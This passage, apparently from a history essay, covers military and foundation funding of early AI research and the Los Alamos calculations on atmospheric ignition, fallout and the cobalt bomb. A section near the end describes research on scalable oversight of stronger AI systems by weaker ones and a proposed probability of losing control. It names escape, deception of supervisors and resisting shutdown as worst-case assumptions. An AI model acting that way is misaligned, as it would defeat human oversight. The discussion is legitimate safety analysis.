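4. Axiom 1.3, with P in place of both A and B, is exactly that formula, so the proof is complete.

The program added each theorem it proved to its list of known formulas. It also had limits on how long it could search, since a heuristic can fail to find a proof. No existing programming language suited this work, so the team invented the Information Processing Language, which handled lists of symbols. McCarthy later borrowed list processing for Lisp, which became the standard language of AI research.

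Contrary to the popular story, Newell and Simon probably did not have a program working on a computer when they arrived at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. Simon worked through the procedure by hand on 15 December 1955, and relatives and students later acted out parts of the program. As his student Edward Feigenbaum remembered it, Simon told a class in January, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine," although no machine had yet run the program. Laird and Rosenbloom date the first proof by computer, of Theorem 2.01, to 9 August 1956. The theorem is (P → ¬P) → ¬P, which means that a statement is false if it implies its own falsehood. The proof substitutes ¬P for A in axiom 1.2, which gives (¬P ∨ ¬P) → ¬P, and then uses definition 1.01 to rewrite the bracketed part as P → ¬P.

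Shrager (2026) repeats the popular story in the introduction to *Executable Archaeology*, but his history of the program says the program was not yet running when the workshop took place. He attributes its best-known result, proofs of 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, to runs on JOHNNIAC in 1957. The program's proof of Theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon sent it to Russell, who had presented the manifesto against hydrogen bombs in 1955, and Russell "responded with delight".

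Shrager also got a 1963 version of the program working again. It proved 16 of 23 theorems in a few seconds on a laptop, and he estimates that JOHNNIAC would have needed hours. The two success rates are not directly comparable because the mix of theorems and the program version differed.

RAND contributed its computer, Shaw's time and Newell's salary to this work. But the Air Force had no use for proofs in elementary logic, and nothing in Simon's account suggests that it had asked for them.

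### SAGE

RAND's college students had done better than the professional crews the researchers had seen in the field. The Air Force therefore hired RAND to train its crews, and in 1955 asked it to help program the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which would replace the old stations. SAGE was a network of computers for detecting Soviet bombers approaching North America and guiding fighters towards them.

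A committee under the MIT physicist George Valley had proposed the basic design in 1950. The design divided the country into sectors, each with its own control centre. Radar stations digitised their signals and sent them to the centre by telephone line. A computer there combined the signals into a track for each aircraft and displayed it on screens. Operators compared the tracks with flight plans to separate friendly aircraft from possible enemies, then used the computer to help choose which fighters to send. All of this had to happen in real time, fast enough for operators to act while the aircraft was still in the air. Lincoln Laboratory developed the system from the Whirlwind computer, and IBM built the machines.

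According to Baum, SAGE had 26 sites, 25,000 telephone lines and 56 computers that cost $30 million each. Estimates of the total cost range from $4 billion to $12 billion, and the usual figure is $8 billion. The whole American defence budget at the time was about $40 billion a year. Without adjusting for inflation, $8 billion is about four times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

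SAGE's programs carried out procedures that people had specified in advance, and officers decided whether to attack, so it was not an AI project. A direction centre still needed more than a hundred officers and airmen for air defence alone, and Marzocco noted that the system increased the number of people required.

SAGE was also soon out of date as a defence. The launch of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, in 1957 drew attention to the threat from missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Its effect on computing lasted longer. Most computer users in the 1950s handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results, whereas SAGE operators sat at a console and got a response at once. Baum, writing for the company that programmed SAGE, had reason to play up its importance. But Volmar (2019), in the history dissertation *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, also finds that most of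 the Air Force's nearly two dozen later command systems descended from SAGE in some way. Some of these systems watched for missiles and occasionally reported attacks that weren't happening.

SAGE also produced programmers. RAND's air-defence group had fewer than six people in the autumn of 1951 and at least 800 five years later. It became a separate company, the System Development Corporation.

### Who paid for Dartmouth

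The Dartmouth workshop was modelled on a military study but had a civilian sponsor. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled getting the idea when he heard about a successful RAND summer study on some defence topic. He thought that several people working full time for a summer might make similar progress on AI. He and his three co-authors sought funding from the Rockefeller Foundation, which had already supported Wiener's research on feedback in the human body.

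McCarthy and his colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, mostly to pay university researchers $1,200 each. They expected IBM and Bell Laboratories to pay their own staff. On 30 November 1955 Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks instead of two months. In his letter, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, he called the grant a "modest gamble" on a field "still difficult to grasp very clearly". McCarthy later remembered asking for $15,000, but the archive is the better source. A little Air Force money also reached the workshop through RAND, which supported its own people.

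The four organisers came from Dartmouth, Harvard, IBM and Bell Laboratories. The visitors included Newell and Simon, Selfridge from Lincoln Laboratory, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play draughts. By McCarthy's account, most people already had summer plans when the money arrived. Some of those invited never came, and almost all the others stayed only briefly, at different times. They did no real joint work, and he doubted they had spent all $7,500. He thought the workshop mattered mainly because it gave the field a name and a declared goal.

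None of the main documents mentions danger to humanity. The proposal treats self-improvement only as a research topic, and Morison expressed caution in his letter only about money. McCarthy's recollections, written more than thirty years later, don't mention anyone at the workshop raising the subject, and the group never produced a final report. The participants exchanged many papers, and one may contain a remark about risk, but no historian seems to have published such a remark. The absence is informative because several of the people involved worked close to nuclear defence, and newspapers had covered the hydrogen bomb heavily since 1954. They knew that scientists had warned of extinction, but apparently saw no reason to issue such a warning about their own work.

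### ARPA, 1958–63

The Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958 in response to Sputnik. Technology's Stories, a history publication, calls ARPA the primary funder of AI research during the field's first two booms and dates the field's dependence on it to around 1958. The funding itself started a few years later. ARPA had no computing office until it founded the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962, six years after the Logic Theorist was created.

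AI researchers had still received military money in the meantime. In 1958 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, to support an AI group, and he agreed enthusiastically. A joint contract with the Army, Navy and Air Force largely funded his laboratory. Companies were a less reliable source. IBM had tolerated Samuel's work and paid for a program that proved theorems in geometry, but McCarthy recalled that it turned against AI in 1959 and stayed hostile until about 1983.

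The new ARPA office had a military purpose. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes it as a step towards a flexible system of command and control, meaning the equipment and procedures commanders use to follow events and give orders. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had worked on air defence at MIT. He emphasised time-sharing most, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. His agenda also included basic research on pattern perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, which covered most of what AI researchers wanted to do.

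In 1963 ARPA gave MIT a first grant, usually put at about $2.2 million, for Project MAC, a time-sharing programme that included the AI group. McCarthy had moved to Stanford by then, and he too came to depend mainly on Department of Defense funding. Licklider argued that commanders needed better ways of working with computers, which required basic research. This argument was broad enough to let researchers keep pursuing their own questions, but it also meant that a few officials in one defence agency could decide how fast the field grew.

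### Edwards's "closed world" and the reply

The historian Paul Edwards has made the best-known case that defence money influenced the ideas of early AI as well as its budgets. *We Defend Every Place*, the first chapter of his book *The Closed World* (1996), describes a way of thinking in which the whole globe was a single system that the United States could watch and control by computer, and every event was a move in the struggle with the Soviet Union. He argues that computers made this strategy seem practical, and that the strategy influenced how engineers designed them.

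His argument about AI has roughly three steps. Military planners wanted people and machines to work as parts of one system. To design such systems, engineers and psychologists began to describe the human operator, like the equipment, as something that takes in information, processes it and acts. Researchers then carried this description into psychology and AI, where it became a theory of intelligence as "heuristic information processing". In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* Edwards also connects the closed world to AI "microworlds", artificial settings with a limited set of objects and rules.

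RAND's laboratory fits this argument well. Newell went there to study organisations, spent years watching how airmen processed information, and ended up simulating thought. Chapman's 1957 paper is even closer to Edwards's language. He explained that the researchers hoped a human crew would show the predictable features of a "closed" system if they gave the men a goal and feedback on their errors.

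One reply is that the same ideas had civilian sources. Polya taught heuristics as part of mathematics, and Simon had studied the limits of human decision making in business and government before he saw a radar map. Chess and elementary logic had provided small, closed problems with fixed rules long before the Cold War, so researchers did not need SAGE to think of them. Civilian money also remained available. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* notes that the Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford foundations expanded their activities alongside the government's, and that funding was not limited to militarily relevant projects.

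The historian Jamie Cohen-Cole agrees that the Cold War mattered, but in *The open mind* he focuses on the ideal of an open-minded citizen, which American policymakers and social critics promoted between 1945 and 1965. The new cognitive science helped them by overturning behaviourism, the view that science could not study the mind or that there was no mind to study. In a 2012 talk, *Rationality, American Politics, and the Science of Human Nature*, he said that cognitive scientists portrayed people as autonomous, creative and flexible, and that this picture served to show that the Soviet system was unnatural. His account is hard to reconcile with Edwards's picture of the mind as a component in a weapons system. Both could be true of different people, since psychologists writing about education and engineers designing a radar station were interested in thought for different reasons.

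The disagreement is partly about how to classify institutions. Historians at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, in a project on "Cold War rationality", describe RAND as straddling the university and military worlds. The Logic Theorist is hard to classify for the same reason. It was a doctoral project in a business school about a problem from Edwardian philosophy, and it ran on a computer at RAND, an Air Force think tank.

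The sums involved support only part of Edwards's case. The RAND figures here are Marzocco's and the SAGE estimate is Baum's:

| Date | Payer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1953 | Air Force | RAND's crew training in one air division, for fourteen months | $1.2 million |
| November 1955 | Rockefeller Foundation | Dartmouth workshop | $7,500 |
| July 1956 | Air Force | RAND's crew training and SAGE programming | $13.2 million |
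| 1950s onwards | Mainly Air Force | SAGE as a whole | About $8 billion |
| 1963 | ARPA | Project MAC at MIT, including its AI group | About $2.2 million |

One SAGE computer cost as much as 4,000 Dartmouth workshops. That is strong evidence that the armed forces dominated American computing in the 1950s, but weaker evidence about AI, because hardly any of the SAGE money went to it. A better measure would be what RAND, IBM and Bell Laboratories spent on salaries and computer time for their AI researchers, but nobody seems to have added this up. Those costs were probably small enough for a company or foundation to cover, as IBM did for Samuel. The sums were much larger after 1963, and it is hard to name a civilian sponsor that would have replaced ARPA.

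Funding figures also can't show where an idea came from. What the researchers read and worked on is better evidence, and in Newell's case it points to sources both inside and outside military research. He learned about heuristics from Polya, and his work in a mock radar station taught him to watch how people process information.

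## The Los Alamos calculations of whether bombs could end human life

In 1942, three years before they had a bomb to test, the physicists who designed the atomic bomb asked whether a single explosion could set fire to the air. After the war they also estimated how many bombs it would take to poison the whole world with radioactivity. The founders of AI left no record of asking whether their machines could endanger humanity.

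According to the essay *Don't Worry*, the idea that a nuclear chain reaction could blow up the world had been around for decades by 1940. But the physicists of the 1940s knew enough about nuclei to calculate whether it could happen.

### Teller's question, 1942

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The group included Teller, Serber, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars. By the traditional account, related in *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023), they soon decided that the bomb was feasible and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. They hoped that the heat of a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, and Teller wondered whether it might ignite other material as well.

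Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller came into the office and asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react to form other nuclei and release energy. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back.

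Compton took the danger more seriously. He drove Oppenheimer to his lakeside holiday home in Michigan, where they discussed it. Compton recalled in his memoirs that they both thought further experiments were necessary to rule out a runaway reaction (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations that followed, so the idea went on "spooking in his mind".

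Bethe was speaking almost fifty years later, and he misdated one of Compton's interviews by more than a decade. But the laboratory's official history supports him on the main point. David Hawkins, who wrote its wartime volume, recorded that staff gave atmospheric ignition "the most careful attention" early in the project. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes a calculation in which burning air lost more energy than it produced at every temperature. Even at about a hundred times the ignition temperature of deuterium, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

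By the time of the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the idea that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on it. But James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators, expected a quick flash, and when he saw a white light that seemed to last for seconds, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

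Hitler apparently heard about a similar danger. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled in his memoirs that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth might turn into a glowing star. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) attributes Germany's decision to give up on a bomb largely to logistics, so the anecdote is poor evidence that fear of extinction stopped anyone from pursuing one.

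### Report LA-602: why the air does not burn

The best-known document on the subject is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Los Alamos report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, the year after Trinity. Popular accounts often mistake it for the paper that cleared the way for the test; Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, dates it to six months before Trinity. The confusion is understandable because there were at least two rounds of work. Bethe's estimate and the calculation that Hawkins described came during the war, so the physicists had their answer before the test. The 1946 report then set out the argument in full.

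The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it, just as a fission chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission.

The heating works as follows. The reaction the authors chose turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus, and gives them 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. An electronvolt is a tiny unit that physicists use for single particles. The products crash into other nuclei and heat them, and hotter nuclei fuse more often. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is

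gain = ½ × n × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, about 4 × 10¹⁹ in ordinary air, and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. The cross-section, σ, is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The paper sets it at 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is roughly the area of the nucleus. This assumes that any two nuclei that touch will fuse.

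Physicists also measure temperature in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to nearly 12 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, nitrogen nuclei would approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres a second. Each would fuse within about seven millionths of a second, and the reactions would release about 1.3 million MeV of energy per second for every nucleus.

The fire cools through its electrons. At these temperatures, electrons have separated from their atoms and move freely among the nuclei. Nuclei collide with the electrons and pass on some of their energy. Whenever an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray, an effect called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy out of the fire.

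The authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It falls as the air gets hotter, because faster nuclei overcome their electrical repulsion more easily:

| Temperature of the air | Energy lost for each unit gained | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 MeV (11 billion degrees) | About 1,000 | 1946 report, as Yiu gives it |
| 3 MeV (35 billion degrees) | 60 | Wartime work, as Hawkins gives it |
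| Just above 10 MeV (about 120 billion degrees) | 1.6 | 1946 report |

The last figure is the lowest value the safety factor reaches. The authors called its decline "disquieting", a word Today I Found Out quotes in *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* But a nuclear bomb reaches only tens of millions of degrees, hundreds of times cooler than even the temperature in the table's first row.

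A bomb would also have to heat enough air. The essay *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, which works through the report step by step, calculates that an alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres. In a smaller fireball, the alpha particles would escape and lose their energy to the cold air outside. A sphere with a radius of 57 metres holds over 900 tonnes of air. Heating just the nuclei in it to 10 MeV would take about 23,000 megatons, or 460 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded, and heating the electrons would take more. Since only about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy is available for this kind of heating, the Trinity bomb was about a hundred million times too weak. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the necessary bomb size at more than 1,000 cubic metres. That much solid uranium would weigh 19,000 tonnes, some 300,000 times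 as much as the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb.

They argued that even a bomb that big would fail, because in a larger fireball the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and take still more energy from them. This process, called inverse Compton scattering, is the reverse of one that Arthur Compton discovered in the 1920s.

### Exaggerating the danger on purpose

In 1946 nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. For this and any other point that seemed questionable, the authors followed a stated policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, although many would release less, and they used the largest plausible cross-section. They also left out effects that would probably have weakened the reaction but that they could not calculate reliably.

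This made the result an upper bound. If a fire goes out even when every unknown favours it, it will also go out in reality, so nobody has to know the true values or their probabilities. Later measurements supported this policy. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to study such reactions. For security reasons, its managers did not tell Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters what the data was for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

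Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that their method couldn't rule out danger from a process nobody had thought of. They mentioned a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the earth and radioactive contamination.

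An oversight of this kind occurred eight years later, when the designers of Castle Bravo assumed that one lithium isotope would not contribute to the reaction and got about three times the yield they expected. A threefold error would erase a safety factor of 1.6 but barely affect a shortfall by a factor of a hundred million, so the shortfall is the better reason for confidence in the conclusion.

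Outsiders were less easily satisfied. In March 1946, before the underwater test at Bikini, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that he worried a bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He was partly concerned about how it would look if the public later learned that scientists had taken even a slight risk of "such a colossal catastrophe" on thin evidence. That month, Bethe published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explaining why neither air nor water could explode.

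### Where "three in a million" came from

Many accounts of Trinity include a number for the risk of destroying the world, which comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In the passage that Yiu reproduces, Compton calls ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and says it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk it. Buck then reports, without quoting him, that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she wrote, and the work went on.

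Horgan's article turns the figure into one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

No known calculation could have produced either number. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. Buck's readers could not have consulted the report anyway, because it was still secret. Wiescher and Langanke say the government declassified it in 1979, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives 1973.

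Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure of three in a million. As far as Kent could find, Compton never corrected Buck's article, although it had him gambling with the future of humanity. Bethe, who was not at the interview, offered two different guesses about what had happened. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, through a colleague who passed on Kent's question, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Compton may well have told Buck that three in a million was the highest risk he would accept, but the claim that a calculation put the risk just below that is almost certainly wrong.

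A three-in-a-million limit on acceptable risk is less cautious than it sounds. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so that chance of killing them all equals an average of about 7,000 deaths, before counting future generations. Kent compared the risks of physics experiments with the rules for radiation hazards and concluded that, to be consistent with those rules, the chance of a global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a quadrillion per year.

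The figure became popular again in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin*. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He added that there were enough good reasons to oppose nuclear war without a false one. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

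### How many bombs would it take to irradiate the world?

Right after dismissing ignition, Hawkins turned to "more immediate and less spectacular global dangers", namely the scale of destruction in a nuclear war and the radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere.

Los Alamos scientists had roughly estimated in 1945 that the radioactive poisoning might take 10 to 100 Supers, according to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. Gizmodo's *In 1945, Scientists Calculated How Many Nukes Could Destroy The World* presents this as the number that would wipe out the human race. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Business Insider interviewed, describes a lower threshold, at which there would be enough radioactivity to interfere with human life and reproduction through cancers, birth defects and genetic damage. That would be a disaster for the species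 but would not necessarily cause its extinction.

In March 1947 the Los Alamos physicist Frederick Reines made a more careful estimate for Nagasaki-type bombs in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947). He calculated the dose to a person on the ground if the fragments of split nuclei from many bombs were spread evenly around the globe, counting the gamma rays that the fragments give off from one hour after an explosion onwards. He took a radiation exposure of about 500 roentgens as lethal.

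The answer depended on where the fragments ended up. If they all settled on the surface, about 900,000 bombs would give everyone 1,000 roentgens, and about 450,000 would give them a lethal dose. If the fragments stayed high in the atmosphere, which Reines considered more realistic, the air below would absorb most of the radiation. The number of bombs needed would then be so large that he expressed it as bombs per person.

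Reines considered his results accurate only to within a factor of 20. For the surface case, that means anything from about 22,000 to 9 million bombs. He ignored beta rays, leftover plutonium and any material that the explosions made radioactive, and he left open how well air mixes between the northern and southern hemispheres. His boldest assumption was that fallout would spread evenly. Real fallout lands in patches, so enormous numbers of people could die from far fewer bombs, while some places might escape even if the world average were lethal.

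The estimate was reassuring in 1947, when a war with hundreds of thousands of atomic bombs was out of the question, but hydrogen bombs greatly reduced the number needed. If half of Castle Bravo's 15 megatons came from fission, about 1,300 bombs of that size would produce as many radioactive fragments as 450,000 Nagasaki bombs. The mechanism was the same as in Reines's paper, but a large arsenal could now contain enough bombs.

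### The "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students proposed that AI developers make a calculation like the one they believed Compton had made. Before building a machine far more capable than people, a company would calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of it. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 per cent. He hoped that if several companies published their figures, governments would become willing to agree on safety rules.

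The paper *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* treats the supervision of a stronger AI system by a weaker one as a contest. Each side has a rating like a chess player's, and the gap between the ratings gives the chance that the supervisor wins. The researchers measured how language models of different ability performed in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. They then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would do, with each trusted system checking a slightly stronger one. They considered a final system rated 400 points above the starting point, a gap at which the stronger chess player would win about ten games for every loss. Oversight of that system would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in the debate and about 9 per cent in the hardest game.

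The historical parallel is weak. Bethe and Konopinski were dealing with electrical forces between nuclei, which Hawkins called "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics". They could replace each unknown with its worst possible value and still show that the fire would go out. Nobody can do the same for AI. It has no agreed equivalent of the largest possible cross-section, and if you make the worst assumption at every step (the system wants to escape, it can deceive its supervisors, nobody can switch it off), you conclude that control fails. A company would have to choose more moderate assumptions, and its result would depend on that choice. Results from games are evidence, but applying them to a machine that doesn't exist yet also requires assuming that escaping control resembles the games.

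People also tend to get the history wrong when they cite it. In a comment on a 2026 petition about the pace of AI development, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that the bomb's makers feared setting fire to "all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with the test regardless. The physicists had been concerned about nitrogen, and they had ruled out the danger before the test. Trinity is therefore not an example of scientists accepting a known risk of extinction to win a race.

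The Los Alamos procedure does carry over to AI. Someone raised the danger early and told the person in charge, and others worked on it before the test. Kent went further for physics experiments, recommending that society agree on an acceptable risk in advance and that people with no stake in the experiment help judge whether it meets that limit. A supporter of the Compton constant could say that this matters more for AI because the science is so incomplete, and that a company that cannot show the risk is small has learned something important. That is a good argument for requiring companies to estimate the risk, but it gives no reason to trust the resulting percentage.

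Reines's paper is a closer precedent than LA-602. Reines gave a range that spanned a factor of 400, and the outcome depended on how many bombs people decided to explode. Teller had made a similar distinction in an October 1945 letter to Fermi, writing that there was not "the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere and that the danger lay in "human behavior".

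## The hydrogen bomb and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb agreed with Teller that the danger was what people would do with it. In the autumn of 1945 they began a public campaign for international control of atomic energy, warning mostly about the threat to cities and civilisation. Detailed public arguments that hydrogen bombs could kill everyone began in 1950, after Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead. These arguments reached a much larger audience after the Castle Bravo test of 1954.

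### The scientists' campaign, 1945–47

According to *A Peril and a Hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of the movement, its main message was that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. In November 1945 a committee of scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, went further. It declared that atomic power could make life "immensely better" but could also "destroy it entirely" (reprinted in Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*). The committee did not explain how the bomb could end all life, so the phrase may have been a figure of speech.

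The campaigners frightened people on purpose. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946. According to the historian Paul Boyer's *Fallout* (1998), the campaigners reasoned that if they made atomic destruction vivid enough, Americans would demand that their leaders remove the danger. Thousands of people did hold debates and write to Congress, and many studied the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a government plan for an international authority that would control uranium mines and the plants needed to make bombs.

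The United States took a revised version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under it, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its veto over punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology is "existentially dangerous", a phrase nobody used in the 1940s. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) partly blames the failure on the scientists, who disagreed among themselves and did not fully back their own campaign.

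The best-known product of the movement is the Doomsday Clock. Scientists from the bomb project's Chicago laboratory founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and put a clock on its cover two years later. The Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* says the image combines midnight, for the apocalypse, with the countdown to an explosion. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the hands at seven minutes to midnight and later said she did so because it looked good to her eye. The editor moved them to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet atomic test, and to two minutes in 1953, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear devices.

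The clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest ever. Its settings are judgements about a changing list of dangers, so this does not mean that the *Bulletin*'s experts think nuclear war is likelier than in 1953. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) notes that the experts began to consider climate change in 2007 and that their latest demands include international guidelines on AI.

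### Szilard's cobalt bomb

On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's order, four scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb on an American radio programme, transcribed as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Bethe said that a single bomb could destroy New York. He also warned that neutrons from the explosion would turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible worldwide.

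Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade the American government to start atomic research in 1939, replied that this would take a very large number of bombs. A secret Los Alamos estimate from the previous November supports him. In *Radioactive Contamination of the Atmosphere by Super Bombs*, Anderson (1949) calculated that about 33 Supers would produce as much carbon-14 as the Earth naturally contains, an amount far below the level people can tolerate.

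Szilard was thinking of a deliberately modified bomb. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a designer could pick one that would stay dangerous for about five years and expose it to the bomb's neutrons. The explosion would carry the material high into the air, and over the next few years it would settle as dust across the whole Earth. He had calculated that 50 tons of neutrons would be "plenty to kill everybody", and that producing them would take about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen.

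Szilard did not name the element when he gave this calculation, but cobalt fits. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter whom the Army had allowed into Los Alamos during the war, worked through the numbers in *The Hell Bomb* (Laurence, 1950). Neutrons produce 60 times their weight in radioactive cobalt, so Szilard's 50 tons of neutrons would make 3,000 tons of it. The cobalt loses half its radioactivity every five years. Laurence quoted Szilard as saying 400 tons of hydrogen instead of 500, perhaps because Laurence's own figure for the neutrons that deuterium gives off leads to 400.

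Spread evenly over land and sea, 3,000 tons of cobalt comes to about six millionths of a gram per square metre. A person outdoors would receive roughly 5 roentgens a day and would reach the 500 roentgens that Reines had taken as lethal in a little over three months. A dose spread over months does less harm than a sudden one, but the exposure would continue for years. Shelters would be of limited use because people would have to stay in them for decades. After an ordinary fission bomb, people can wait for the worst to pass, since the fragments are more than 2,000 times weaker after a month than after an hour.

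Harrison Brown, a chemist on the programme, asked whether any nation would really kill everyone on Earth rather than accept defeat. Szilard did not know, but he thought a country losing a war could threaten to do it, and that no opponent would dare ignore the threat, which would make the country "invincible".

The technical objections were about quantity and distribution. At 26,000 tons of TNT per pound, 500 tons of deuterium would release about 26,000 megatons, as much as 1,700 Castle Bravo explosions. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Robert Bacher called this "stretching probability a long way". Bacher, who had helped lead the work at Los Alamos and had been one of the first atomic energy commissioners, also objected to the idea that frightening citizens enough would prevent war. His technical point soon looked weaker. By 1960 the American stockpile had a total yield of about 20,500 megatons,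 though much of that came from fission.

James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked Szilard's argument in detail later in 1950. According to a newspaper report, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he agreed that a cobalt bomb might come close to killing everyone, and estimated that it would cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion and take five to ten years. But he doubted that it would kill the human race "to the last man" because, according to The Harvard Crimson (1950), some areas would stay relatively uncontaminated. Szilard's figure, like Reines's, depends on fallout spreading evenly, which is its most serious weakness. The *Crimson*'s writer was more disturbed that the *New York Times* had covered the dispute in its science column, and called that "a hell of a place for it".

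No country seems to have built a cobalt bomb. Szilard had shown how a hydrogen bomb could threaten the species, but only if someone designed it to. Others made broader claims. Two weeks before the broadcast, Albert Einstein had said that a successful hydrogen bomb would make the "annihilation of any life on earth" technically possible. Laurence called the weapon the greatest threat to the survival of the human race "since the Black Death". The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people but did not come near to ending the species, so writers who used the language of extinction did not always mean it literally.

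### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954 far exceeded its predicted yield. The bomb exploded close to the surface of a coral reef, and the fireball vaporised millions of tons of coral. Radioactive material stuck to the particles, and the wind carried them east over inhabited islands.

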